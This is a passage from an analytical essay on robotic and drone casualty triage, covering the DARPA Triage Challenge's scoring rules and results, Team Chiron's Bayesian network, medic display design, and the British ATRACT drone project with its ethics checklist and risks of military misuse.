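A medic in the field is closer to the vital-signs columns, where hardly any team passed 80%. Even 80% would produce many false alarms for a rare treatment. Suppose 50 of 1,000 casualties need chest decompression, and an algorithm is right about 80% of those who need it and 80% of those who don't. It flags 40 of the 50 and 190 of the other 950, so more than four in five alarms are false. (APPRAISE-HRI, the cleared vital-sign app, would score about 70% on this measure if only its highest level counted as an alarm, though it had a different task.)

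These algorithms provide recommendations for a patient who already has someone beside him. The robots make oversight harder because a medic may have to act on a report about a person he has never seen.

### What a robot reports and what a guess is worth

For the 2025 event, DARPA's *Systems Competition* page lists what each casualty report could contain and the points for each field.

| Field | Possible answers | If right | If wrong |
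|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Coordinates | +5 | 0 |
| Severe haemorrhage | Present, absent | +4 | −2 |
| Respiratory distress | Present, absent | +4 | −2 |
| Heart rate and breathing rate | A number for each | +1 each | 0 |
| Injuries to head, torso, arms and legs | Normal, wound, not testable; also amputation for limbs | +1 each | −1 each |
| Alertness of eyes, speech and movement | Such as normal, abnormal, absent or not testable | +2 each | −2 each |

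A complete and correct first report earned 25 points, with bonuses for speed. Teams could earn more by reassessing casualties whose condition had changed.

These rules rewarded guessing. A robot that decided by coin toss whether a casualty was bleeding severely would gain four points half the time and lose two the other half, an average gain of one point, compared with zero for leaving the field blank. A team therefore did best to answer whenever it had more than a one in three chance of being right. A robot lost the same two points whether it missed severe bleeding or reported it falsely.

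For the 2026 final, DARPA split the basic skills into four tests, called gates: finding casualties, rapid triage, detailed injuries, and vital signs. Rapid triage used five categories. The two urgent categories were bleeding that needs treatment within five minutes and airway or breathing trouble that needs it within ten. The other three were non-urgent and able to walk, non-urgent and unable to walk, and deceased.

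In the rapid triage gate, the score for each answer depended on how much of the run remained when the team submitted it. In a five-minute run, a correct category submitted after one minute earned four fifths of the credit for that casualty, and a wrong one lost two fifths. Here too, a guess raised the expected score if its chance of being right was above one in three. DARPA capped the number of casualties a team could report, but that discourages invented casualties more than invented symptoms. Teams could not withdraw or revise a report at this gate, whereas a medic would want a robot to correct its mistakes at once.

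The scoring here also penalised every wrong category equally. A robot lost no more for labelling a bleeding man "deceased" than for labelling a walking man unable to walk. The rules define a deceased casualty as unresponsive with no detectable vital signs, but whether a robot can detect vital signs from two metres depends on its sensor. An unconscious man in thick clothing might fit the definition while his heart is still beating. On a real battlefield, the label should read "no signs of life detected", and somebody should check whether the casualty is alive.

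The definition of severe haemorrhage also leaves out casualties who are bleeding internally but show little blood, because it requires visible active bleeding or blood on at least four regions of the body. In the example of three casualties and one tourniquet, the man with fragments in his belly may be one of them. If he is breathing normally, a robot would get full marks for calling him non-urgent. Actors cannot bleed internally, so the competition could hardly have tested this. But most of the fatal bleeding in the Eastridge study was in the trunk, and a high score is little evidence that a robot can find those casualties.

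### A crash by day and an ambush by night

In September and October 2025, nine teams sent their robots into a simulated daytime crash of a C-130 transport aircraft and a simulated night ambush at a training site in Perry, Georgia. Smoke, darkness and rubble hid some of the casualties, and some walked around. DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the scores.

| Team | Aircraft crash (place) | Night ambush (place) | Total |
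|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 (1st) | 192 (4th) | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 (2nd) | 247 (3rd) | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 (4th) | 279 (1st) | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 (3rd) | 162 (6th) | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 (6th) | 278 (2nd) | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 (5th) | 181 (5th) | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 (8th) | 110 (7th) | 143 |
| Robotika | 36 (7th) | 0 | 36 |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DART, entered by the research organisation Battelle, won overall despite scoring 64% less at night than by day. It came first at the crash and fourth at the ambush, while UAS-DTU came sixth at the crash and second at the ambush. On these figures, the overall winner would have been the wrong choice for a commander who expected to fight at night.

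The fall in DART's score does not measure the effect of darkness. The courses may have offered different numbers of points, and four teams scored higher at night. Each total also rests on one run per course, so a broken part or bad luck could account for much of a team's change. Derek Paley, who leads the University of Maryland's RoboScout team, says in the University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* that "there are a million ways for a complex system like this to break". (The zeros may also be misleading, because a team received no score for a scenario unless it reached a minimum standard.)

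RoboScout won an award for finding the most casualties but came second on points. Finding casualties and assessing them are different tasks, and a medic may value help with finding them more, since he can examine a casualty himself once he knows where to go. An army buying such a system would need separate figures for each task, measured in daylight, darkness and smoke over many more than two runs.

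### Turning partial readings into a probability

A robot's sensors often see only part of a casualty, and their readings can conflict. Team Chiron, with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, tried to deal with both problems by using a Bayesian network, which is a set of signs linked by probabilities. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, describe the method and its first field results. They had no suitable data from mass-casualty events to train on, so they built the network from expert opinion:

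1. Three specialists, each with over ten years of emergency work in the field, explained which signs go together. For example, they said that the loss of a leg almost always causes severe bleeding.
2. The engineers turned these statements into probabilities. A strong link became 0.8 to 0.95 and a moderate one 0.4 to 0.6, while a weak one stayed close to how common the sign is anyway. The specialists then reviewed the results.
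3. In the field, separate detectors looked for bleeding, wounds, breathing trouble and alertness. Each one sent a label, such as "wound", if it got a result.
4. The network took those labels as given and calculated the probability of every sign that had no label.

In mathematical terms, the network multiplies together the probability of each sign given the signs that point to it:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

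The "parents" of a sign are the signs with an arrow leading to it. The network estimates a missing sign by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit what the detectors found.

Suppose a robot detects that a man has lost a leg, but smoke hides the ground and the bleeding detector returns nothing. If experts put the probability of severe haemorrhage after such an injury at 90%, the network outputs that probability, and the robot can report severe haemorrhage as present.

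Now suppose the detector does return a label, "absent". To combine this with the evidence of the missing leg, we need to know how reliable the detector is. Using invented figures, say it returns "absent" for 90% of people who are not bleeding severely and 30% of those who are. The missing leg gave odds of 9 to 1 that the man is bleeding severely. An "absent" label is a third as common among people who are bleeding severely as among those who are not, so the odds fall to 3 to 1. That is still a 75% probability, so the medic should still go to him.

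The network that Chiron used could not make this second calculation. Its detectors came from separate groups that supplied no measure of confidence, so the network treated every label as certain. An "absent" label would have brought the probability of haemorrhage to zero, whatever had happened to the leg. The follow-up paper, *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026), says the network resolved contradictions between detectors, but also that it took their labels as direct evidence. The network can therefore fill gaps sensibly, but it has no good way to account for detector errors. Both papers propose adding confidence scores later.

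The two papers report the same field data, from 20 casualties across two scenarios at the 2024 event. With nine signs for each casualty, there were 180 possible answers. The table shows four of the signs and the total. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published counts.

| Sign | Detectors alone: right | Detectors alone: wrong | With network: right | With network: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
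| Severe haemorrhage | 6 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| Respiratory distress | 5 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Head injury | 0 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Movement | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| All nine signs | 25 | 30 | 96 | 75 |

Rusiecki and colleagues emphasise that correct answers rose from 14% to 53% of the 180, which is a large improvement. For severe haemorrhage, the network doubled the number of right answers and added only one wrong one. Over all nine signs, however, wrong answers rose from 30 to 75. For movement, the robot went from giving no answers to giving 19, most of them wrong. A medic who gets no answer knows that he has to look for himself, but he has no such warning when the answer is wrong.

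In the follow-up paper, Rusiecki and colleagues also compare the network with a method that picks each answer at random. A method that always gives the most common answer would have been harder to beat. If 15 of the 19 casualties assessed had no head injury, a program that always answered "normal" would have matched the network's score on that sign.

Team Chiron's *Human-Machine Teaming for Stand-off Triage* suggests that AI might complete triage in five minutes instead of 15 and make errors 5% of the time, compared with 15% for people. The slides present these figures as a hypothesis rather than results. In the 2024 field runs, 44% of the answers from Chiron's full system were wrong, although an error about one sign does not necessarily put a casualty in the wrong category.

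### When "normal" means that nobody looked

Chiron's head-injury detector returned nothing for any of the 20 casualties, so every head assessment in the table was inferred from other signs. A medic who read "head: normal" on his phone would assume that the assessment came from a camera image of the head.

The competition rules partly distinguish an uninjured body part from one the robot could not examine. For alertness, a robot can answer "not testable" if something covers both eyes, if an injured jaw prevents speech, or if rubble hides the limbs. In 2025 it could also give that answer for injuries. In the detailed-injury gate of the 2026 final, teams earned credit only for injuries they reported, so a leg without an entry might have been uninjured or hidden under a wall.

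Medics in the final saw less than the judges did. Their phones had to show where each casualty was, whether he was urgent, and whether he had severe haemorrhage or respiratory distress. The rules did not require the display to show uncertainty, the time of the reading or which parts of the body the robot had seen. Nor did the display have to include a picture of the casualty, although each report to the judges did.

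In the tourniquet example, suppose the three casualties are behind a building and a robot reaches them before the medic. A fallen door covers the legs of the man with the thigh wound. The robot sees his face and chest, measures normal breathing and hears him answer a question. If it reports "non-urgent, no severe haemorrhage", every reading behind the report is correct, but the man may still bleed to death. The medic needs a display that distinguishes the following situations.

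| What the robot did | What the phone should show | What the medic can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Saw blood spreading from the thigh | "Thigh bleeding, seen 12:04", with a picture | Somebody should take him the tourniquet now |
| Saw both legs and no blood | "No leg bleeding seen, 12:04" | He can probably wait, but needs another look |
| Could not see the legs | "Legs not seen" | He may be bleeding |
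| Saw a missing leg but not the ground | "Bleeding likely, not seen" | Go to him, and check on arrival |
| Never searched that area | A shaded patch on the map | There may be other casualties there |

A robot should lower a casualty's priority only because of something it observed. If it could not see the places where he might be bleeding, it should list him as unknown rather than non-urgent. But rubble and smoke could leave half the casualties unknown, and a long list of unknowns would hardly help a medic decide where to go first. The robot can shorten the list by trying another angle before it reports, or by asking a casualty to move his legs. It can also rank the unknowns, placing a silent man with hidden legs above one who is talking.

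Whether the phone should show a percentage is less clear. Chiron's probabilities began as phrases like "almost always", and 20 casualties are far too few to test whether 90% of the people given a 90% chance of bleeding are in fact bleeding. Until somebody has run that test, "likely, not seen" describes the evidence better than "90%". A medic with casualties waiting is no more likely than the Dutch professionals to read explanations, so the phone should show one short status and give the rest only when the medic taps it. A robot with a loudspeaker could say "legs not seen" to a medic who has no hand free for the phone.

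### The casualty who is not on the map

Chiron's robots missed one of the 20 casualties. The researchers knew he was there, so they could count nine missing answers for him. A medic's phone would have shown no sign that anyone was missing.

Josh Gaus, an engineer on RoboScout, says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots tend to miss people who are half-buried in rubble, concealed by foliage or missing a limb. "If they haven't been shown something in a training data set, they'll miss it," he says. That is probably too absolute, since detectors sometimes recognise things unlike their training examples, but the people missing from the map are still not a random selection. A soldier who has lost a leg may be both harder for the software to recognise and more in need of a tourniquet than anyone it found.

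A map can make this worse by looking complete. Medics who would otherwise know they have to search may instead go from marker to marker and assume the unmarked ground is empty.

The medic himself is badly placed to check, because he is treating the people the robots did find. The job should go to a named person who is not treating anyone, such as the soldier who launched the robots. He could compare the number of casualties found with the number of people in the unit, and send a robot or a person to any ground that the sensors did not cover. The head count would not help with civilians or enemy wounded, so the map of searched ground matters more. (A map of everyone on a battlefield could also help an army choose targets, a risk that the British ATRACT project tries to limit.)

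The same person could look at the pictures, and might notice within seconds that a door is covering a man's legs and change "non-urgent" to "unknown". The competition's rules forbade team members to confirm or reject the machine's triage categories, mark casualties on an image or submit reports by hand. Tech Briefs' *Inside DARPA's Push to Reinvent Battlefield Triage* describes the programme as "keeping humans firmly in control", which is true of treatment, since medics choose whom to go to, but in the competition humans had no control over the report itself.

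The ban makes sense in a contest, because otherwise a sharp-eyed operator could win with a mediocre machine. But it also means the scores don't measure how many errors a human reviewer would catch or how much the review would delay the reports. An army that wanted a person to check the robots' findings would have to measure both itself.

### Medics and robots on the same course

Medics and robots first worked together in the challenge at the 2025 event, when four teams and US Army medics took part in a demonstration separate from the scored runs. RoboScout gave its medics a phone display of the casualties its drones had detected. Its robot dogs carried loudspeakers and microphones to call out to the medics and pick up their replies. Battelle reports that its system earned "high praise from medics". This praise suggests that the equipment was usable, but not that the medics reached the right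 people sooner.

The 2026 final put numbers on the teamwork. The four best teams from the gates went on to a medic-robot course, with two runs by day and two by night for each team. The two highest scorers then met in a single championship run. Teams had at least an hour to show the medics how to use the display. The robots started first, and the medics followed ten minutes later. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for the final sets out the score:

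| Measure | Points available |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treat before they die | 20 |
| Speed and accuracy of the machines in locating casualties | 25 |
| Speed and accuracy of the machines' first triage category | 25 |
| Accuracy of evacuation priorities | 15 |
| Right choice of casualties for the first vehicles | 15 |
| Bonus if the machines run autonomously for at least 60% of the time | 15 |

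Half of the basic 100 points depend on how well the machines locate and sort casualties, so a team could earn them even if its medics ignored the machines. The autonomy bonus is worth as much as raising the share of severely injured casualties treated in time from 25% to 100%. If one team steered its robots by hand and its medics saved all 16 people who would otherwise die, it would tie with a team whose robots ran by themselves and whose medics saved four of the 16, all else being equal. The total score is therefore a poor guide to how many lives a system would save, although DARPA has a good reason to reward autonomy, since a unit under attack may have nobody free to steer a robot.

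For the first measure, DARPA tracked the medics' positions and counted a casualty as treated if a medic arrived with enough time left to treat him. The score did not depend on whether the medic chose the right treatment or noticed errors in the robot's report.

The timing rules also favoured the robots. Casualties' conditions did not begin to change until the medics entered, so nobody got worse during the robots' ten-minute head start, even though the same rules define urgent bleeding as needing treatment within five minutes. The head start could be realistic if gunfire keeps the medics back, but the wounded would go on bleeding in the meantime. The score does not show whether a medic who could go in at once should wait for the robots. The robots could also request the locations of casualties who had "died" during the run, which would not be possible on a battlefield.

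### RoboScout's win and the missing comparison

RoboScout won the final at Disaster City, a training site in Texas, in November 2026 and received $1.5 million. According to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026), the scenario was a tornado that had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and basements or slumped in cars, while others lay on the ground or wandered about asking for help. The team used custom-built drones and three Spot robot dogs.

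RoboScout had come third in 2024 and second in 2025, so its win was probably not a fluke. But beating the other finalist does not show how many of the 54 people the robots found or put in the right category. The minimum standards for the smaller prizes were modest. A team could win the prize for finding casualties even if it missed 40% of them, or about 22 people in a scene with 54.

The final also lacked a comparison with medics working alone. If the medics treated 70% of the severely injured in time, the robots might have helped a lot or made no difference. The robots might even have made the medics do worse, because they had to stop to read their phones or went to people the robots had wrongly marked as urgent.

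DARPA could have made this comparison at little extra cost. It already had the course, the actors, the medics' tracked positions and a set time at which each untreated casualty would die. It only needed to send in some medics, chosen at random, without robots, and to use medics who had not seen the course before. Violante points out that researchers cannot study real disasters as they would laboratory experiments, so staged disasters offer the best chance to make this comparison.

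Such a trial should count casualties on the robots' map separately from those the robots missed. The map might help medics reach the casualties it shows several minutes sooner, but delay help for the missed casualties because nobody is looking for them. The average across both groups could improve even if more of the missed casualties died.

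## Drone assessment with ethical limits: the British ATRACT project

ATRACT (A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage) was a British attempt to build a system that lets medics combine drone video with readings from sensors soldiers are already wearing when they get hurt. By contrast, the robots that DARPA tested in field exercises had to assess casualties without touching them. Four universities worked on ATRACT, with a budget of £850,000 according to The Engineer's *Aerial AI project aims to save lives on the battlefield*. Edge Hill University, which led the project, lists it as running from April 2023 to April 2026.

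The researchers wanted to help medics in the first ten minutes after an injury, at a time when cheap shoulder-launched missiles have made helicopter evacuation more dangerous. Drones may also carry some of the wounded. Newdick (2026), in *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield*, reports on footage of a six-rotor drone lifting out a wounded Ukrainian soldier. ATRACT's drone, by contrast, only observes. The team also wrote an ethics checklist to use while building the system, so the project is a chance to see how far such rules constrain a design.

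### From the drone to the medic

Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *ATRACT*, describe a system that works in five steps:

1. A small drone films the soldiers. Software finds each person in the picture and follows him from frame to frame.
2. A sensor on each soldier's chest measures heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement, and sends the readings by radio to a base station.
3. One neural network condenses the video of a soldier into 512 numbers, and another condenses his sensor readings into 128. The system joins the two lists and picks one of six actions that he might be performing.
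4. The system sorts him into low, mild or severe injury.
5. A person reviews the result and makes the final decision.

The software must also match each body in the video to the right sensor. When soldiers cross paths or leave the picture, it can attach one soldier's pulse to another's body. Ahmad and colleagues corrected such mix-ups in their recordings by comparing positions and paths. In live use, an uncorrected swap could produce two wrong assessments even though both sensors were working properly.

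The interface shows the drone video together with the sensor readings and the system's assessment. The medic reviews the result after the software has assigned a severity and before anyone acts on it, which puts the medic in the loop. So far, this check exists only in the project's diagrams and plans. Ahmad and colleagues report no trial in which a medic used the display, approved a result or caught an error, and they leave more sophisticated human supervision to future work. Edge Hill had promised to field-test the system. The team flew the drone and filmed people outdoors, but the project's ethics team wrote in an article published two months before the project ended that the drone had "not yet reached the testing phase".

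### Cadets with borrowed vital signs

The people in the film were healthy cadets from a school in Shropshire. They acted out four injured behaviours (an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking then collapsing) and two uninjured ones (crawling and running).

The cadets were only acting out their injuries and did not have the vital signs of injured people, so the researchers altered the readings for three of the behaviours, using a model trained on the records of more than 90 intensive-care patients. They matched the arm injury to patients with bleeding, the head injury to patients with brain injury, and the collapse to patients in cardiac arrest.

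The model compresses a patient's readings and diagnosis into a short code, then rebuilds the readings from it. Once it had learned to do this, the researchers could feed in a healthy cadet's readings with a diagnosis attached and get back readings shifted towards that diagnosis. Training minimised a combined error:

L = α × L_A + L_B

L_A measures how badly the model rebuilds the readings, plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution. L_B measures how badly a second network predicts the diagnosis from the code, and α sets the balance between the two. Because lowering L_B favours codes that make the diagnoses easy to tell apart, the altered readings may differ more clearly between diagnoses than those of real casualties.

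The researchers checked that the altered readings were closest, on average, to those of the intended group of patients. This is evidence that the model imitates intensive-care patients, but it does not show that wounded soldiers resemble them. A man shot in the arm, for example, may have lost very little blood. Using public records did spare the team from experimenting on wounded people, and there was no obvious source of better data.

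### What 85.7% accuracy means

The headline result is that the system classified actions with 85.7% accuracy. The table shows how that compares with simpler versions.

| What the system used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Heart rate alone | 25.6% |
| Posture alone | 57.1% |
| All four sensor signals | 57.1% |
| Video alone | 71.4% |
| Video and the cadets' real readings | 71.4% |
| Video and altered readings | 85.7% |

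Using the cadets' real readings gave no better results than video alone. Results improved only after the researchers altered the readings to match the action each cadet was performing, which gave the system a clue to the right answer. It is unclear from the paper whether they altered the test recordings in the same way. If they did, the improvement may come partly from that clue, which would not be available with a real casualty.

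The test was probably very small. Ahmad and colleagues do not give its size, but 22 of the 23 accuracy figures in their two results tables are rounded sevenths, as a test of seven clips would produce. A score of 85.7% would then mean six clips right out of seven, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to almost 100%, and the whole gain from the altered readings would be one more correct clip.

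The researchers also tried an existing video network called R(2+1)D, which reached the same 85.7% but made different mistakes. Their own network needs about a thirty-seventh as much computation, an advantage for equipment soldiers have to carry, although it took slightly longer to run.

| Acted behaviour | ATRACT's own network | R(2+1)D |
|---|---|---|
| Arm injury | Mistaken for walking and collapsing | Right |
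| Head injury | Right | Mistaken for an arm injury |
| Limping, collapsing, crawling, running | Right | Right |

Mistaking an arm injury for a collapse would probably cause over-triage, but mistaking a head injury for an arm injury looks more dangerous, because the medic might delay examining someone whose brain is swelling. The effect would depend on how the system converts actions into levels of severity, and Ahmad and colleagues report accuracy only for the actions.

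Another dangerous mistake would not count as an error in this test. The researchers classed crawling as uninjured, but a soldier shot through the thigh may crawl to cover. The system could recognise his crawling correctly and still class him as uninjured. In the tourniquet example, the man with the thigh wound lies quietly, which matches none of the six actions. The classifier has no "none of these" category, so it would still assign him one of the six.

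A system that can recognise a limp cannot necessarily judge how serious the injury is. A twisted ankle and a torn artery can both make a man limp, but they differ in how much blood he loses. The cadets were not bleeding, so to learn the difference, a system would need recordings of real casualties linked to the injuries that doctors later found, much like the hospital records that the US Army used to validate APPRAISE-HRI.

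Ahmad and colleagues explain the network's results with heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that most influenced each result. For the head injury, the network relied heavily on the hand that the cadet had raised to his head, which the researchers count as a meaningful cue. That cue helps to recognise someone acting out a head injury, but it would be missing in an unconscious casualty. The network got the arm injury wrong, and the heat map showed that the background had partly influenced the result. Heat maps like these help developers find faults, but a medic would probably learn more from a short description such as "hand on head, no wound seen".

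### What the ethics checklist demands

Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth, led the project's ethics work. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains the approach, and *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist* (Lee, Kenning and colleagues) sets out the questions. Five of the eight headings come from the defence ministry's AI principles. The other three, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence, come from medical ethics.

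Developers first mark whether they have dealt with each heading, then document their reasoning in detail. The team planned to repeat this at regular intervals, according to minutes from the MOD (2024). Lee was presenting to the ministry's AI ethics panel, of which he is a member, and they discussed automation bias and the difficulty of assuring a medic and machine as a team.

The article and the checklist set several firm limits:

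- The drone must not have a lethal autonomous weapon mode.
- It must never authorise or carry out a life-or-death clinical action by itself.
- Medics must be able to override the system or reject its information.
- Fixed rules, which Lee and colleagues call "ethical hard stops", should protect physical safety and enforce the boundaries of the Geneva Conventions where software can identify them.

The limit on spying is less strict because the checklist leaves the developers to answer whether the drone can describe the surroundings "without becoming an intelligence source".

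Developers must document the sources and labels of their data, obtain consent where relevant, and use a sample of appropriate quality and size. They must look for bias by race, sex and age throughout the system's life. They must record false positives and false negatives, have people verify them, and keep records that let an outside auditor trace each recommendation to the data and model behind it. They must also plan how to decommission the drone, its data and its models.

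ATRACT's published results meet only some of these demands. The team obtained written consent, disclosed that it had altered the readings and reported which behaviours the system confused. But Ahmad and colleagues give no test size and no error rates by skin tone, sex or age. Lee and colleagues say the team sought training images of people with a wide range of skin tones and ages, yet the accuracy figures come from young cadets. Longo cites research in which skin tone was one of several factors that affected heart-rate estimates from a drone's camera. Those estimates were off by 14.3 beats a minute overall and failed in a third of recordings. ATRACT's chest sensors avoid that problem, but nobody has reported whether its video network works equally well for everyone.

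The checklist cannot reliably catch such gaps because it contains no numbers. It calls for a sample of "appropriate" size but sets no minimum, and it sets no error rate at which the team would have to stop. Lee and colleagues suggest that later tests could set thresholds for triage time, accuracy for each wound type and operator workload. Without numerical limits, a developer could answer every question in good faith after testing the system on only seven clips.

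### When a medical drone finds targets

Lee and colleagues give particular attention to mission drift, in which people gradually use a system for something other than its original purpose. Their example is Spot, the robot dog that RoboScout used to find casualties. Its makers designed it to inspect hazardous places, but police later used it for routine patrols.

ATRACT could be adapted for targeting with little change. Its software already finds soldiers from the air and distinguishes those who are running or crawling from those who have collapsed. That information could help a medic choose whom to reach first, or help an artillery officer choose where to fire again. The Engineer reports that the project's potential intellectual property includes a way to locate soldiers in a camouflaged scene, which could find a soldier under a net equally well whether or not he was wounded.

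Misuse of medical drones could deprive the wounded of their protection. Lee and colleagues point out that a medical unit loses its protection under the Geneva Conventions if an army uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Soldiers on the ground cannot tell whether a drone above them is measuring pulses or looking for targets, so once they learn that one medical drone has directed fire, they have reason to shoot at others.

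An army could try to enforce the limits through the system's software, the terms of its purchase, or orders to its users.

| Limit | Software | Procurement | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon use | Leave out weapon controls | Ban connections to targeting systems | Forbid anyone to choose targets from the footage |
| No spying | Delete images of unhurt people and log every viewing | Require outside audits of the logs | Keep the footage from intelligence staff |
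| Medic can override | Provide a quick way to reject a result | Test whether busy medics can use it | Protect medics who use it |
| No unfair bias | Warn when image quality is poor | Refuse delivery until error rates are acceptable for each group | Report missed casualties |

The drone is unarmed, but software cannot stop a person from reading coordinates off the screen and radioing them to direct an attack. Deleting images and restricting who receives them leaves less to misuse, but an army with full control of the system could change those settings or copy the trained model to another drone. Lee and colleagues also suggest geofencing, which confines a machine to a set area, but somebody must be able to redraw the boundary when the fighting moves.

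One of the proposed hard stops conflicts with the medic's authority. Lee and colleagues recommend "non-overridable casualty priority rules" to prevent an enemy from redirecting the drone by imitating a commander's voice. Yet their checklist also includes a requirement that medics be able to override the system. Both demands can be met if the lock blocks remote orders but allows changes by the medic treating the casualties. Locking out the medic too would be dangerous, because he may be the only person who knows that the blood has run out. The system would therefore have to verify who is giving an instruction, and Lee and colleagues already recommend cryptographic authentication.

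A ministry can use procurement to require tests before anyone depends on the system. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of US policy proposals about autonomous weapons, recommends that Congress require AI systems to pass certification. It also proposes a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. Certification would suit triage well, because a ministry could refuse a system whose developers had tested it only on actors. A minimum decision time would help less, because five seconds do not help a medic who cannot look at the screen. Procurement terms bind the supplier more firmly than the ministry, which can waive its own conditions.

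Command must deal with the misuse that software and contracts cannot prevent. An officer whose soldiers are under fire will be strongly tempted to look at medical footage that shows where the shots are coming from, so he should not control the footage or review the logs. An army could put the medical service in charge of the drone and its recordings, and have auditors outside the officer's chain of command check who has viewed them. Misuse would still be possible, but it would be harder to hide.

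### Choosing which signs count

Even a drone that nobody misuses will favour some casualties over others, because its designers decide which signs count as urgent. Longo describes these as "distributive judgements" that take effect before any supervisor acts. One example is the Aerial Remote Triage System, a procedure for sorting casualties with a drone's camera and loudspeaker. Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues (2021), in *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones*, assess signs in this order:

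| Sign | Priority |
|---|---|
| Major bleeding | Red (first) |
| Can walk | Green (third) |
| Cannot walk but responds to the loudspeaker | Yellow (second) |
| Seems unconscious but shows signs of life | Red (first) |
| Seems unconscious and shows no signs of life | Violet (a responder must check in person) |

The violet category exists because the researchers thought it unethical to declare someone dead from a distance. Other choices are more debatable. A casualty who can walk but is bleeding internally goes into the lowest-priority group. Someone who has been deafened by the blast or does not understand the language may not respond, and may therefore rank above a casualty with the same wound who waves at the drone.

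Experts disagreed about some of these choices. Álvarez-García and colleagues surveyed a panel of 15 and measured agreement as (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2), where n is the number who agreed and N is the number who answered. The score is 0 if half agree and 1 if everyone does, and the researchers required at least 0.49. The order of the signs scored only 0.17, with about 58% agreeing. After watching a video, the experts split evenly on whether a drone is useful for seeing if an unconscious person is breathing. If an operator misses shallow breathing, a living casualty could be classified as violet instead of red.

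ATRACT's designers made similar choices when they classed crawling as uninjured and matched arm injuries to bleeding. Their decision to sort people by severity may matter even more, because the most severely injured casualties are not always the most urgent to treat. A man with an unsurvivable head wound is severely injured but may be expectant under TCCC. A medic who works down a list ordered by severity could reach him before a man whom a tourniquet would save.

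Like any tool that relies on army-issued sensors, ATRACT also favours the people who wear them. Under the checklist, a badly wounded civilian should come before a less seriously wounded allied soldier, but the system would have to assess the civilian from video alone. *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* raises the related question of whether the Geneva Conventions require armies to use medical drones for enemy wounded as well.

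A medic who approves the word "severe" on a screen cannot see any of these choices, and correcting one casualty's category does not change them for the next. The checklist makes the operator responsible for "ultimate legal and ethical judgements", although developers following it must also map who is responsible at each stage. The people who choose the signs should be responsible for that choice. Before engineers train a model on the list of signs, military doctors could settle it and publish it with their reasons and the kinds of casualty it is likely to rank too low.
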